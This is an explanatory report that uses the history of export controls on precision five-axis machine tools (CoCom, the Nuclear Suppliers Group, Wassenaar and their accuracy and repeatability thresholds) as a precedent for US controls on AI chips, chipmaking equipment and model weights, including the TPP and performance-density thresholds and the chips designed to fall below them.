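# Export controls on precision machine tools as a precedent for controlling AI chips and model weights

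## Machine tools, AI chips and how export controls work

An export control is a law that requires a company to get its government's permission before it sells certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Western states have restricted sales of precision machine tools in this way since 1949, because the machines that cut parts for airliners can also cut parts for submarines, missiles and nuclear weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has placed similar restrictions on the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and on the equipment that makes those chips. The machine-tool controls are much older, so there is a long record of how exporters, buyers and governments behaved under them.

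### What a precision machine tool does

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts, grinds or otherwise shapes metal and other solid material into parts. A mill cuts with a rotating tool, a lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter, and a grinder finishes a surface with an abrasive wheel. An ordinary mill moves along three straight axes: side to side, back and forth, and up and down. A five-axis machine adds two axes of rotation, so the tool can also tilt relative to the part. With five-axis simultaneous control, all five axes move at once, and the tool can follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade in one pass. A person could not coordinate these movements by hand, so a dedicated computer, the numerical controller (CNC), turns the programmed shape into instructions for each axis.

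*Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009) explains that extra axes save time and reduce the chance of error. With fewer axes, the operator has to stop the machine and reposition the workpiece or carry it to another machine. The length of the straight axes determines the size of the part. Mills with slides many metres long cut aircraft structures, and small ones cut engine parts and medical items. Positioning accuracy and repeatability also matter for export control. Positioning accuracy is how far the machine's actual position may lie from the commanded one, in micrometres, and repeatability is how closely it returns to the same position each time.

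The military uses of these tools follow from the shapes they can make. Watts and colleagues, drawing on a US Defense Department list of critical technologies, name submarine and ship propellers (quiet ones in particular), turbine and compressor blades, small parts for gyroscopes, and nuclear weapons. A badly shaped propeller makes noise that sonar can pick up. Gyroscopes, which keep a missile's guidance system oriented, need bearings with a very fine finish. A gas centrifuge for enriching uranium spins a thin-walled cylinder so fast that an uneven wall would throw it out of balance. The US regulation on nuclear exports, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, covers these rotor tubes, the bellows that join them and the caps that close them. It also notes that an enrichment plant needs so many of certain components that the quantity ordered can be an important indication of what the buyer is doing,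 a point that applies well beyond centrifuges.

The same machines make aircraft parts, car parts, and diesel engines for locomotives. Applicants for US export licences have also listed moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. An official cannot tell from the machine alone which of these the buyer plans to make, so the controls have to cover the buyer as well as the goods.

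### From a shared list to a penalty

Export controls on milling machines and chips follow much the same sequence, starting with a list of controlled goods. Governments whose companies make the goods agree on the list, because otherwise a buyer refused by one country could go to another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear and nuclear-related exports, considers whether proliferators have sought an item, whether states can control it, and whether doing so would be useful. Each entry has a threshold, the technical value above which an item needs a licence. In 2009, the only criterion for five-axis mills and grinders was the number of axes that could move together. Because no list can cover every relevant item, the group added a catch-all in 2004, under which members should also require permission for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive.

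Each state then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, decides together with other departments. They have 39 days to decide on an application, not counting time spent waiting for information about the buyer or resolving disagreements between departments. Disputed applications go to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second one above it. Between 2001 and 2007, BIS processed 217 applications for five-axis mills, grinders and similar machines. It approved 184, returned 30 (mostly because the applicant had not supplied requested details) and denied three because of sanctions or a risk of diversion. At the time of the 2009 assessment, a US company could ship the same machines to any of 31 countries without a licence.

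Officials can also change a control without changing the list of controlled items, by changing how they review licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse a licence unless the applicant can show that it should be granted, while under "case-by-case review" they consider each application without presuming the answer. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products from the stricter standard to the looser one for buyers in China and Macau. The chips still needed a licence, but applicants had a better chance of getting one.

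An approved licence usually comes with conditions. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, a supplier should obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the goods and an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that it will be asked before the goods are passed on. The January 2026 chip rule sets more conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and the sale must not delay American orders. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips over a network.

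Checks take place before and after delivery. For the chips, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the product matches the application. For machine tools, several manufacturers have installed sensors that disable a machine if someone moves it, and some can read over the internet what a customer's machine has been cutting. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the government can bar a company from exporting at all.

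### CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar

Three groups of states have drawn up export control lists that cover machine tools. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the NATO allies formed in 1949 and Japan later joined, coordinated restrictions on exports to communist states. Its 17 members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, having concluded that its East-West focus no longer made sense after the Cold War.

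The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, and in 1978 it published its first guidelines, which covered goods made specially for nuclear use. Iraq got around them by buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed ones. In response, the group adopted a second list in 1992, for dual-use goods. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples. The group now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China.

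States agreed in December 1995 to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, and it became operational in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. They share control lists for arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides for itself which exports to license.

The American chip controls did not begin in any of these groups. The export control historians John Krige and Mario Daniels wrote in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that the United States was essentially acting alone, and that such controls work only if every producer of the technology complies.

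### AI chips, chipmaking equipment and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations in parallel. US rules rate such chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Developers link thousands of chips to train a large model and then use more to run it. Like milling machines, chips can be used for many purposes, and Krige and Daniels mention self-driving cars, payment for groceries by face recognition, and surveillance of China's Uighur minority. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

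The manufacturing half of that policy covers chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the hardest of this equipment to replace.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent. A US rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while trusted buyers kept their access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It was the first US rule to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026.

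The precedent fits these goods unevenly, as a comparison of some practical properties shows.

| | Machine tool | Chipmaking equipment | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gains | The ability to make parts | The ability to make chips, with the rest of a production line | Computing power | A working model, given chips to run it |
| How it crosses a border | As heavy freight | As heavy freight, often in many crates | In a server or a suitcase, or as computing power over a network | As a file |
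| Useful life | Decades | Many years | A few years before newer chips overtake it | Often months before a better model appears |
| Need for the supplier afterwards | Repairs, parts, controller software | Frequent servicing and parts | Small | None |

Machine tools make other things, so their nearest counterpart is chipmaking equipment. Refusing to sell either one denies the buyer everything the machine would have produced over its working life. The match is imperfect because one good mill can cut a propeller by itself, while a lithography machine is useless without the many other machines in a chip factory. Suppliers of chipmaking equipment therefore have more points at which to apply a control.

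Chips are capital goods too, but companies trade them in quantities that no machine-tool licensing office ever had to handle. US producers, which were minor suppliers compared with those in Germany and Japan, shipped 14 five-axis machines to China from 2004 to 2007. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent alone received approval for 150,000. These figures show the scale of licensing, but they are not deliveries. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling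 AI chips to China by November 2026. An inspector can visit 14 machines, but with hundreds of thousands of chips, officials have to rely on samples, paperwork and the buyer's own records. A few missing chips also matter much less than a missing machine tool, because a handful of chips will not train a leading model.

Chips are also much easier to use remotely than machine tools. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one in a data centre abroad. The chip stays outside China but its computing power crosses the border, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) points out. A navy could order propellers from a foreign workshop, but the workshop would still have to ship them. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule against this remote access, which requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand,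 Indonesia and Brazil. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in such data centres.

Model weights resemble machine tools less than AI chips do. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. Customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and regulators can't identify a suspicious buyer by the size of an order, because one copy is enough.

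### Three tests and a measure of success

Export controls tend to fail because of diversion, rival production or commercial pressure, so any control can be judged by how well it holds up against each.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that the licence or the law does not allow. A buyer may lie about the end use, a trader in a third country may resell the goods, or an approved customer may move a machine to another plant. How often this happens matters, and so does how soon anyone finds out, because if officials enforce the control only years later, the machine has already been used.

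Rival production is the growth of supply outside the controls, whether in the restricted country itself or in a state that has not joined them. BIS has a formal version of this test, called foreign availability, which requires that goods be available in fact, from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. A single prototype at a Chinese trade fair would not meet these conditions, and neither would a large supply of inferior machines.

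Commercial pressure comes from exporters, who lose sales to foreign competitors and ask their governments for relief. TechSpot reports, for example, that Jensen Huang, while chief executive of Nvidia, lobbied President Trump to keep the controls loose and let the company ship some chips directly to China, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Because that argument also concerns rival production, the two tests are hard to keep apart in practice.

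Delay and added cost are a more useful standard for judging a control than complete denial: how many years later the target gets a capability, how much more it pays, and how much worse its substitutes are. Complete denial is too strict because governments do not aim at it for most dual-use goods, as the 184 approvals out of 217 show, and a determined industrial state will eventually get hold of some machines or learn to build them. Officials have long thought in terms of delay. Krige and Daniels write that from the 1970s the main goal of the American system was to keep a lead of at least one technological generation, and Phenomenal World, reviewing a book by the same historians, describes the earlier Cold War aim as "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the stated purpose of the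 December 2024 chipmaking rules is likewise to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its home-grown chip industry.

Export controls can delay a rival, but they also harm suppliers, who lose sales, wait longer for licences and see customers learn to buy elsewhere. A two-year delay may not be worth the loss of the exporting country's industry, though that depends on what the rival would have done in those two years.

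This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, so defenders and critics can dispute whether it caused any lag in the target country. The better evidence is indirect, such as the prices buyers paid for smuggled or second-hand goods, or a continued preference for foreign machines where domestic ones were on sale. The value of a given delay also differs between goods. Three years is a short time in the life of a milling machine but more than one generation of AI chips. For weights, the delay ends when the first copy gets out.

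## Where the technical threshold is set

Exporters have to work out whether a control list covers their products, and officials have to be able to check the answer. Neither can measure how dangerous a product is, so the list sets limits on properties that a maker can test and print on a data sheet, such as the number of axes or the error along each one. The choice of property matters as much as the limit, because makers can design products to fall just outside the controls, and no single number captures everything that makes a product useful to a weapons programme.

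### What the machine-tool entries cover

The Wassenaar list covers machine tools in item 2.B.1, which the United States copies into its own list as entry 2B001. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a separate item, 1.B.2, with its own US entry, 2B201. Both items apply to machines that cut or remove metals, ceramics or composites and can take a numerical controller. A mill sold without a controller still counts if the maker's specifications allow for one, so exporters cannot avoid the controls by shipping the two separately.

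Both lists classify machines by how they cut, then by how many axes can move together and how precisely each straight axis moves. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the nuclear group's list. The October 2019 version, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), covers a milling machine if it has any one of three features: positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres (µm) on a straight axis, two or more rotary axes that can follow a contour, or five axes that can move together. The accuracy limit is also 6 µm for lathes that can machine diameters above 35 millimetres, and it is 4 µm for grinders (a human hair is roughly 70 µm thick).

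The nuclear group's list exempts milling machines with more than two metres of travel and an error above 30 µm, and machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms. Wassenaar has similar exceptions and in 2012 added one for machines that make dental prostheses. These exceptions work because the machine can physically make only the harmless product, so a general-purpose mill in a dental laboratory does not qualify.

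### How a maker tests accuracy

A limit of 6 µm means little unless everyone measures the same way, so both lists rely on ISO 230-2, an international standard for testing machine tool axes. Under the nuclear group's instructions, the tester keeps the machine and the measuring instruments at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test, while the slides move continuously. The instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine. The tester then moves one axis to a series of target positions, with the other axes held at mid-travel, and records how far from each target it stops.

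After several runs, each target *i* has an average miss, *m*ᵢ, and a standard deviation, *s*ᵢ, which describes the scatter around that average. In recent editions of the standard, the two measures are, in simplified form:

Positioning accuracy = the largest (*m*ᵢ + 2*s*ᵢ) − the smallest (*m*ᵢ − 2*s*ᵢ)

Repeatability = the largest 4*s*ᵢ

Accuracy includes both the average error and the scatter, while repeatability includes only the scatter. For both, a smaller figure means a better machine. The 1988 edition of the test standard, which the nuclear group still used in 2019, counts three standard deviations on each side instead of two. The same machine therefore gets a worse figure under the older test, so 6 µm on the nuclear list can't be compared directly with a Wassenaar limit.

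A maker can measure five machines of a model and use the average results for the whole model instead of testing every machine. If a model narrowly misses the control list, the maker should confirm its figures every eighteen months, so that officials know which products fall just outside the controls. The nuclear group applies this rule to milling machines and lathes with an accuracy of 8 µm or better.

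ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014) applies only when axes are tested one at a time, but five-axis machines are subject to export controls because their axes move together. A machine with five individually accurate axes can still cut a poor propeller blade if its controller coordinates them badly, and the standard test would not reveal the problem.

### The shoe-sole problem

Until 2012, the Wassenaar entry for five-axis milling machines controlled them by number of axes, regardless of precision. Axes were easy to count, and their number was a fair indicator of military value when such machines were rare and went mostly to aerospace companies.

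Axis count became a weaker proxy as other industries discovered how much time five-axis machines saved. Makers of shoe-sole moulds and cattle-breeding equipment did not need the precision of a missile plant, but they wanted to shape a curved part without repositioning it, so their machines needed licences too. Watts and colleagues counted 588 US applications for machine tools under entry 2B001. More than a third of them, 217, were for five-axis machines, which the list controlled regardless of how precisely they cut.

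In 2009, Watts and colleagues recommended that the United States make it easier to export five-axis mills of certain accuracies where foreign makers already offered comparable machines, as they found in China and Taiwan. They also recommended that it persuade the other members of both supplier groups to add a limit on positioning accuracy to the five-axis entry. They regarded this limit as a stopgap and preferred volumetric accuracy, which describes the tool's error anywhere in the machine's working space and so is closer to what the buyer of a five-axis machine is paying for.

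The accuracy limit for five-axis mills dates from December 2012, when the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2012) recorded an expanded entry for these machines. The United States implemented it in June 2013 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). The new limits varied with axis length, since a long slide is harder to make accurate than a short one. The same revision changed the limit for lathes and four-axis mills from 4.5 to 3.0 µm, which relaxed the control because only the more precise machines now needed a licence.

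It is hard to say how much of this the 2009 study caused, because Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus among some forty states, each with its own machine-tool industry to consider, and US agencies were already drafting proposals when the study began. The members adopted a change that matches the study's second recommendation, but they did not adopt volumetric accuracy.

The nuclear group did not make the same change. Its October 2019 list still included every mill with five axes that could move together, regardless of accuracy, apart from the exceptions above. A shoe-mould machine of modest precision therefore remained on the nuclear list after it had dropped off the other one, and an American exporter still had to check the nuclear entry for each destination.

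### From accuracy to repeatability

The accuracy limit lasted two years. At the end of 2014 the members replaced it with unidirectional positioning repeatability, which measures the scatter when an axis approaches its target from one direction. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) shows that the members rewrote the entries for lathes, mills and grinders.

Positioning accuracy was a weak basis for control because a buyer could improve it after the sale without changing the hardware. Suppose an axis has no error at one end and an 8 µm error at the other, with the error growing evenly in between and a standard deviation of 0.2 µm at every point. Counting two standard deviations on each side, its accuracy is (8 + 0.4) − (0 − 0.4), or 8.8 µm, far outside the 3.0 µm limit that applied to short axes. But the 8 µm error is the same on every run, so an engineer can measure it with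 a laser and store a table of corrections in the controller, which brings the accuracy to about 0.8 µm. A seller could therefore deliver the machine uncorrected and off the control list, and the buyer could correct it afterwards. The rules required makers to test with all available compensation switched on, but makers chose which compensation to make available.

The repeatability of that axis is 0.8 µm before and after the correction, because a compensation table cannot remove random scatter. Repeatability therefore indicates how accurate a skilled user could make the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives essentially this reasoning, describing repeatability as the best accuracy a machine can reach and saying that the change to repeatability might close a loophole created by compensation.

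| Travel of the straight axis | Limit agreed in 2012 (positioning accuracy) | Limit agreed in 2014 (repeatability) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 3.0 µm | 1.1 µm |
| 1 m to under 2 m | 4.5 µm | 1.4 µm |
| 2 m to under 4 m | 4.5 + 7 × (length − 2) µm | 1.4 µm |
| 4 m and over | The same formula, which gives 18.5 µm at 4 m | 6 µm |

A five-axis mill needs a licence if any of its straight axes is at or below the limit for its length. Later revisions lowered the limit for axes under a metre to 0.9 µm and kept the limits of 1.4 and 6 µm for longer ones. Lathes and four-axis mills now have limits of 0.9 µm for axes under a metre and 1.1 µm for longer ones.

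The limits in the two columns are closer than they look. The 2015 notice mentions a factor of one to three between accuracy and repeatability, for classifying used machines whose makers never published the newer figure. Multiplying the 2014 limits by three gives 3.3, 4.2 and 18 µm, which are almost the old limits for the shortest axes, for axes between one and two metres, and for axes of four metres. For axes between two and four metres, however, the members loosened the control when they changed the measure. At three metres the old formula gave 11.5 µm, while three times the 2014 limit is 4.2 µm, so a mill of that size with an accuracy of 10 µm needed a licence in 2014 and probably did not a year later.

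### Total processing performance

Chips gave the officials who wrote the 2022 controls a similar problem. They wanted to catch processors that train large AI models and leave out those in phones, cars and office computers. They chose the measure now called TPP, which the regulations define as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can do at its theoretical peak. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running a neural network consists mostly of these operations. Data sheets usually count each as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed the maker advertises. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that advantage, so a maker cannot change the result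 much by quoting a different format. The calculation must also leave out sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that can double the advertised speed.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. At 8 bits it does 624 trillion, which also gives 4,992. The October 2022 rule set the threshold at 4,800, so the A100 was only 4 per cent over it.

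Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, which was exactly the speed of the A100's links. This second condition made sense in principle, because chips that train a model together have to share their results constantly.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, but links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with its links slowed in the same way. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit. Nvidia could legally sell both chips to China without a licence. The slower links were a disadvantage, but engineers could plan around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

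### Performance density and the chips below it

In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test, and a TPP of 4,800 or more became enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. For chips below that level, BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

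The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a silicon area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If the chip were cut into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density. The 2023 rule would still cover each piece, because it applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Four equal pieces would each have a TPP of 1,248, which is too low for the rule to cover.

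A second, lower band covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could ship these to China after notifying BIS and waiting for a response. The band worked like the eighteen-month check on machine tools that narrowly miss the list, except that it let the government object to a particular sale.

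Nvidia then designed three more chips for China. The best known, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower band. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing power disabled. The disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the controls would have applied. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1. The smaller L2 was much denser, at about 5.3, but its TPP of 1,544 was too low for any category.

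| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

The A800 kept all of the A100's computing power, so the 2022 rule did little to restrict China. The H20, which was designed to comply with the later rule, had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, which made it considerably less useful for training. BIS had learned from its first attempt. A well-placed threshold is supposed to result in chips like the H20, which comply with the rule but are less capable.

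The H20 could read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100 at about 3,350, and neither TPP nor density measured this. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip rereads the model's weights from memory for each new word or fragment of a word, so memory speed often limits how fast the answer appears. This made the H20 good at running models, though it was weak for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The government allowed sales to resume that summer.

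### The limits of January 2026

By that time the measure had a gap like the one compensation had opened in positioning accuracy. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of it with its next rule, in January 2026, which set two limits for chips that could receive case-by-case review for China and Macau. The TPP must be under 21,000, and total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its working memory, must be under 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either figure stays under a presumption of denial.

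The 4,800 line still determines whether a data-centre chip needs a licence, while these limits determine how officials treat the application. The H200, with a TPP of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the rule names, does 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,912, less than half a per cent below the limit of 21,000. Its memory runs at about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of around 36,000, is far above the TPP limit.

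Officials set this threshold to fit two chips that were already on sale, whereas a company had designed the A800 and the H20 to fit existing thresholds. They also made it harder for companies to do this again. The rule's summary restricts the easier review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. The definition of memory bandwidth covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, and makers must include any memory connection left out of that total in the figure for links, so they can't hide bandwidth by moving memory elsewhere.

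The rule sets no limit on link speed, although applicants must report it, along with memory capacity and peak power use. It also uses TPP to cap exports, limiting the total TPP shipped to half of US sales.

### How fast each line ages

The limit for the smallest five-axis mills has tightened by less than a fifth since 2014, from 1.1 to 0.9 µm. Metal slides, bearings and screws improve slowly, and heat limits how precise they can be. That is why the Nuclear Suppliers Group could keep a 6 µm limit, measured under a 1988 standard, on a list it issued in 2019. A limit for machine tools may be poorly set, but the error changes little from year to year.

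Limits for electronics on the same Wassenaar list became outdated much faster. The 2012 revision raised the limit for signal analysers, instruments that examine radio signals, from 40 to 85 megahertz of bandwidth, and the 2014 revision raised it to 170 because ordinary Wi-Fi equipment had reached that level. For programmable chips, the members dropped one measure in 2012, which Bureau of Industry and Security officials called "arbitrary and problematic", and raised the limit on its replacement from 200 to 500 gigabits per second two years later. The timing of these changes reflects the members' annual meetings as much as engineering, but the difference from machine tools is too large to be explained by the meeting schedule.

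AI chips improve even faster. The best Nvidia chip had a TPP of about 5,000 in 2020, 16,000 in 2022 and 36,000 in 2024. Officials set a threshold just below the A100, and within a few years it was about a seventh of the leading chip's performance. If the government leaves such a threshold unchanged, the control tightens every year without a new decision, and the restricted buyer falls further behind.

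Consumer goods also exceed the threshold, just as the five-axis machines for making shoe moulds did. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the 2023 rule covered it. Nvidia disabled some of its circuits and sold the modified card in China as the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. If officials raise the threshold to keep up, as they in effect did for China in January 2026, they give up part of the lead, and they have only months to decide how much.

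Officials setting thresholds for machine tools had far more time than those setting them for AI chips. Watts and colleagues proposed an accuracy limit in July 2009, Wassenaar members agreed to one in December 2012, and US exporters could use it from June 2013. Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100 in less time than this process took.

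## Agreement among the supplier countries

A threshold binds only the countries that apply it, so the supplier countries need to agree on which sales to refuse as well as which items to list. Their arrangements have differed mainly in how much say one government has over another's exports.

### CoCom's veto

CoCom was never based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that did not want to advertise their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted goods, including metalworking machinery, computers and telecommunications equipment. A related body, ChinCom, handled restrictions on China.

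A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, although governments could decide alone on some less sensitive goods. The rules for five-axis machines were among the strictest. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1996), its report on machine-tool sales to China, that a five-axis sale needed prior notification and the unanimous consent of the other members.

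Any member could therefore stop another member's sale. The United States, which usually wanted the tightest controls, could now block European and Japanese exports. The rule also protected exporters whose governments obeyed it. A German company that lost a Chinese order could expect no French company to take it, because France would have needed German consent for the same sale.

The veto worked only if governments submitted sales to the committee, which depended on companies describing their machines honestly. The companies in the 1987 propeller scandal did not. Members also had to refuse one another's requests, and they became reluctant to do so in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. A government that wanted its own exceptions also had good reason not to object to another's. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions grew to thousands a year. The United States was partly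 responsible, because as it asked for more exceptions, so did its partners. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

### Wassenaar's shared list

When CoCom ended in March 1994, its members lost the power to veto one another's sales. They agreed to keep controlling five-axis machines but dropped the notification requirement, according to GAO. Each country would control dual-use goods at its own discretion, according to a companion report on telecommunications sales, also titled *Export Controls* (1996).

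This soon affected American decisions too. In the summer of 1994 US officials debated whether to let a Chinese state company buy used machine tools from an aircraft maker in Ohio. Commerce Department officials supported the sale, arguing in part that the buyer could get similar or better machines from foreign suppliers. A few months earlier the United States could have blocked sales by many of those suppliers. American industry sources later counted fifteen large five-axis machines that Chinese buyers had acquired between 1993 and 1996, all from Western European makers.

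Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides for itself which exports to approve. The arrangement names no target states, although most members had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind when they founded it. Members tell each other about sales they have refused, but one member's refusal does not oblige another to refuse. A government that approves a sale another has turned down should report this within 60 days, by which time the machine may already have shipped. Under the stricter guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a government should consult the one that refused before it approves essentially the same sale. For machine tools on both lists, this preserves a little of CoCom's procedure, but the government that refused first can object but cannot block the sale.

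Wassenaar requires unanimity to change its control lists, and Russia is a member. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, kept selling sensitive goods to unstable destinations, and used the members' exchange of information to gather intelligence. One member's objection could block a sale under CoCom, but under Wassenaar it can block a new control while sales continue.

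Some members have responded by agreeing on controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers, metal 3D printers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. Acting outside the arrangement avoids the Russian objection, but each government has to write the new control into its own law, on its own timetable.

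### How evenly members applied the list

Countries that share a control list may still treat the same buyer differently. In a 2009 assessment of five-axis machines, Watts and colleagues judged the partners' controls comparable to the American ones. They took American licensing times from BIS records and asked exporters, foreign trade associations and foreign officials at machine-tool shows how other countries handled licensing. Other governments asked applicants for the same information and sent applications to their defence, foreign affairs and intelligence departments, much as BIS did.

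Waiting times for export licences differed among the supplier countries, most of all for sales to China. An American company waited on average about three and a half months for a licence to sell a five-axis machine there, while European and Japanese companies waited about three months and Swiss companies two to four weeks. The American average for all destinations was 70 days.

The average gap between the United States and Japan or most of Europe was therefore only about two weeks, which seems too little to decide many sales of a machine that takes months to build. The slowest cases and the uncertainty hurt American exporters more. Of the 33 licences that BIS issued for China from 2001 to 2007, 11 took five months or longer, and one company waited 12 months for one licence and 18 for another. Foreign officials sometimes told an exporter early on, formally or informally, whether approval was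 likely, so the company could promise the machine when it signed the contract, while an American company could say only that it had applied. American producers blamed the controls for lost orders, many of which went to German and French makers.

Switzerland, which never joined CoCom, exported more of these machine tools than the United States. Its faster licensing shows how much discretion national governments have. The study compares procedures and waiting times but not decisions, so it does not establish whether Swiss officials were more lenient or more efficient. Two licensing offices can ask for the same documents and still disagree about whether a particular Chinese factory is a safe customer.

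American industry thought the supplier countries disagreed. Paul Freedenberg, a lobbyist for the Association for Manufacturing Technology, the American machine-tool makers' trade group, wrote that the United States had found itself alone in trying to keep advanced technology from China while its former CoCom partners took most of the market. BIS records support only part of his account. The United States licensed five-axis sales to China and rarely denied an application for such a machine, whatever the destination. However, Watts and colleagues concluded that long waits and burdensome conditions appeared to discourage exporters from seeking licences, and one exporter told them that the uncertainty and delay offset the financial rewards of the five-axis business.

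### The argument over CoCom's record

Scholars disagree about whether CoCom's stronger rules achieved much. Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic, arguing that control lists grow over time, that longer lists are harder to enforce and give partners more reason to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working abroad to acquire foreign technology. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union held had come through its intelligence services, by open or secret means. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

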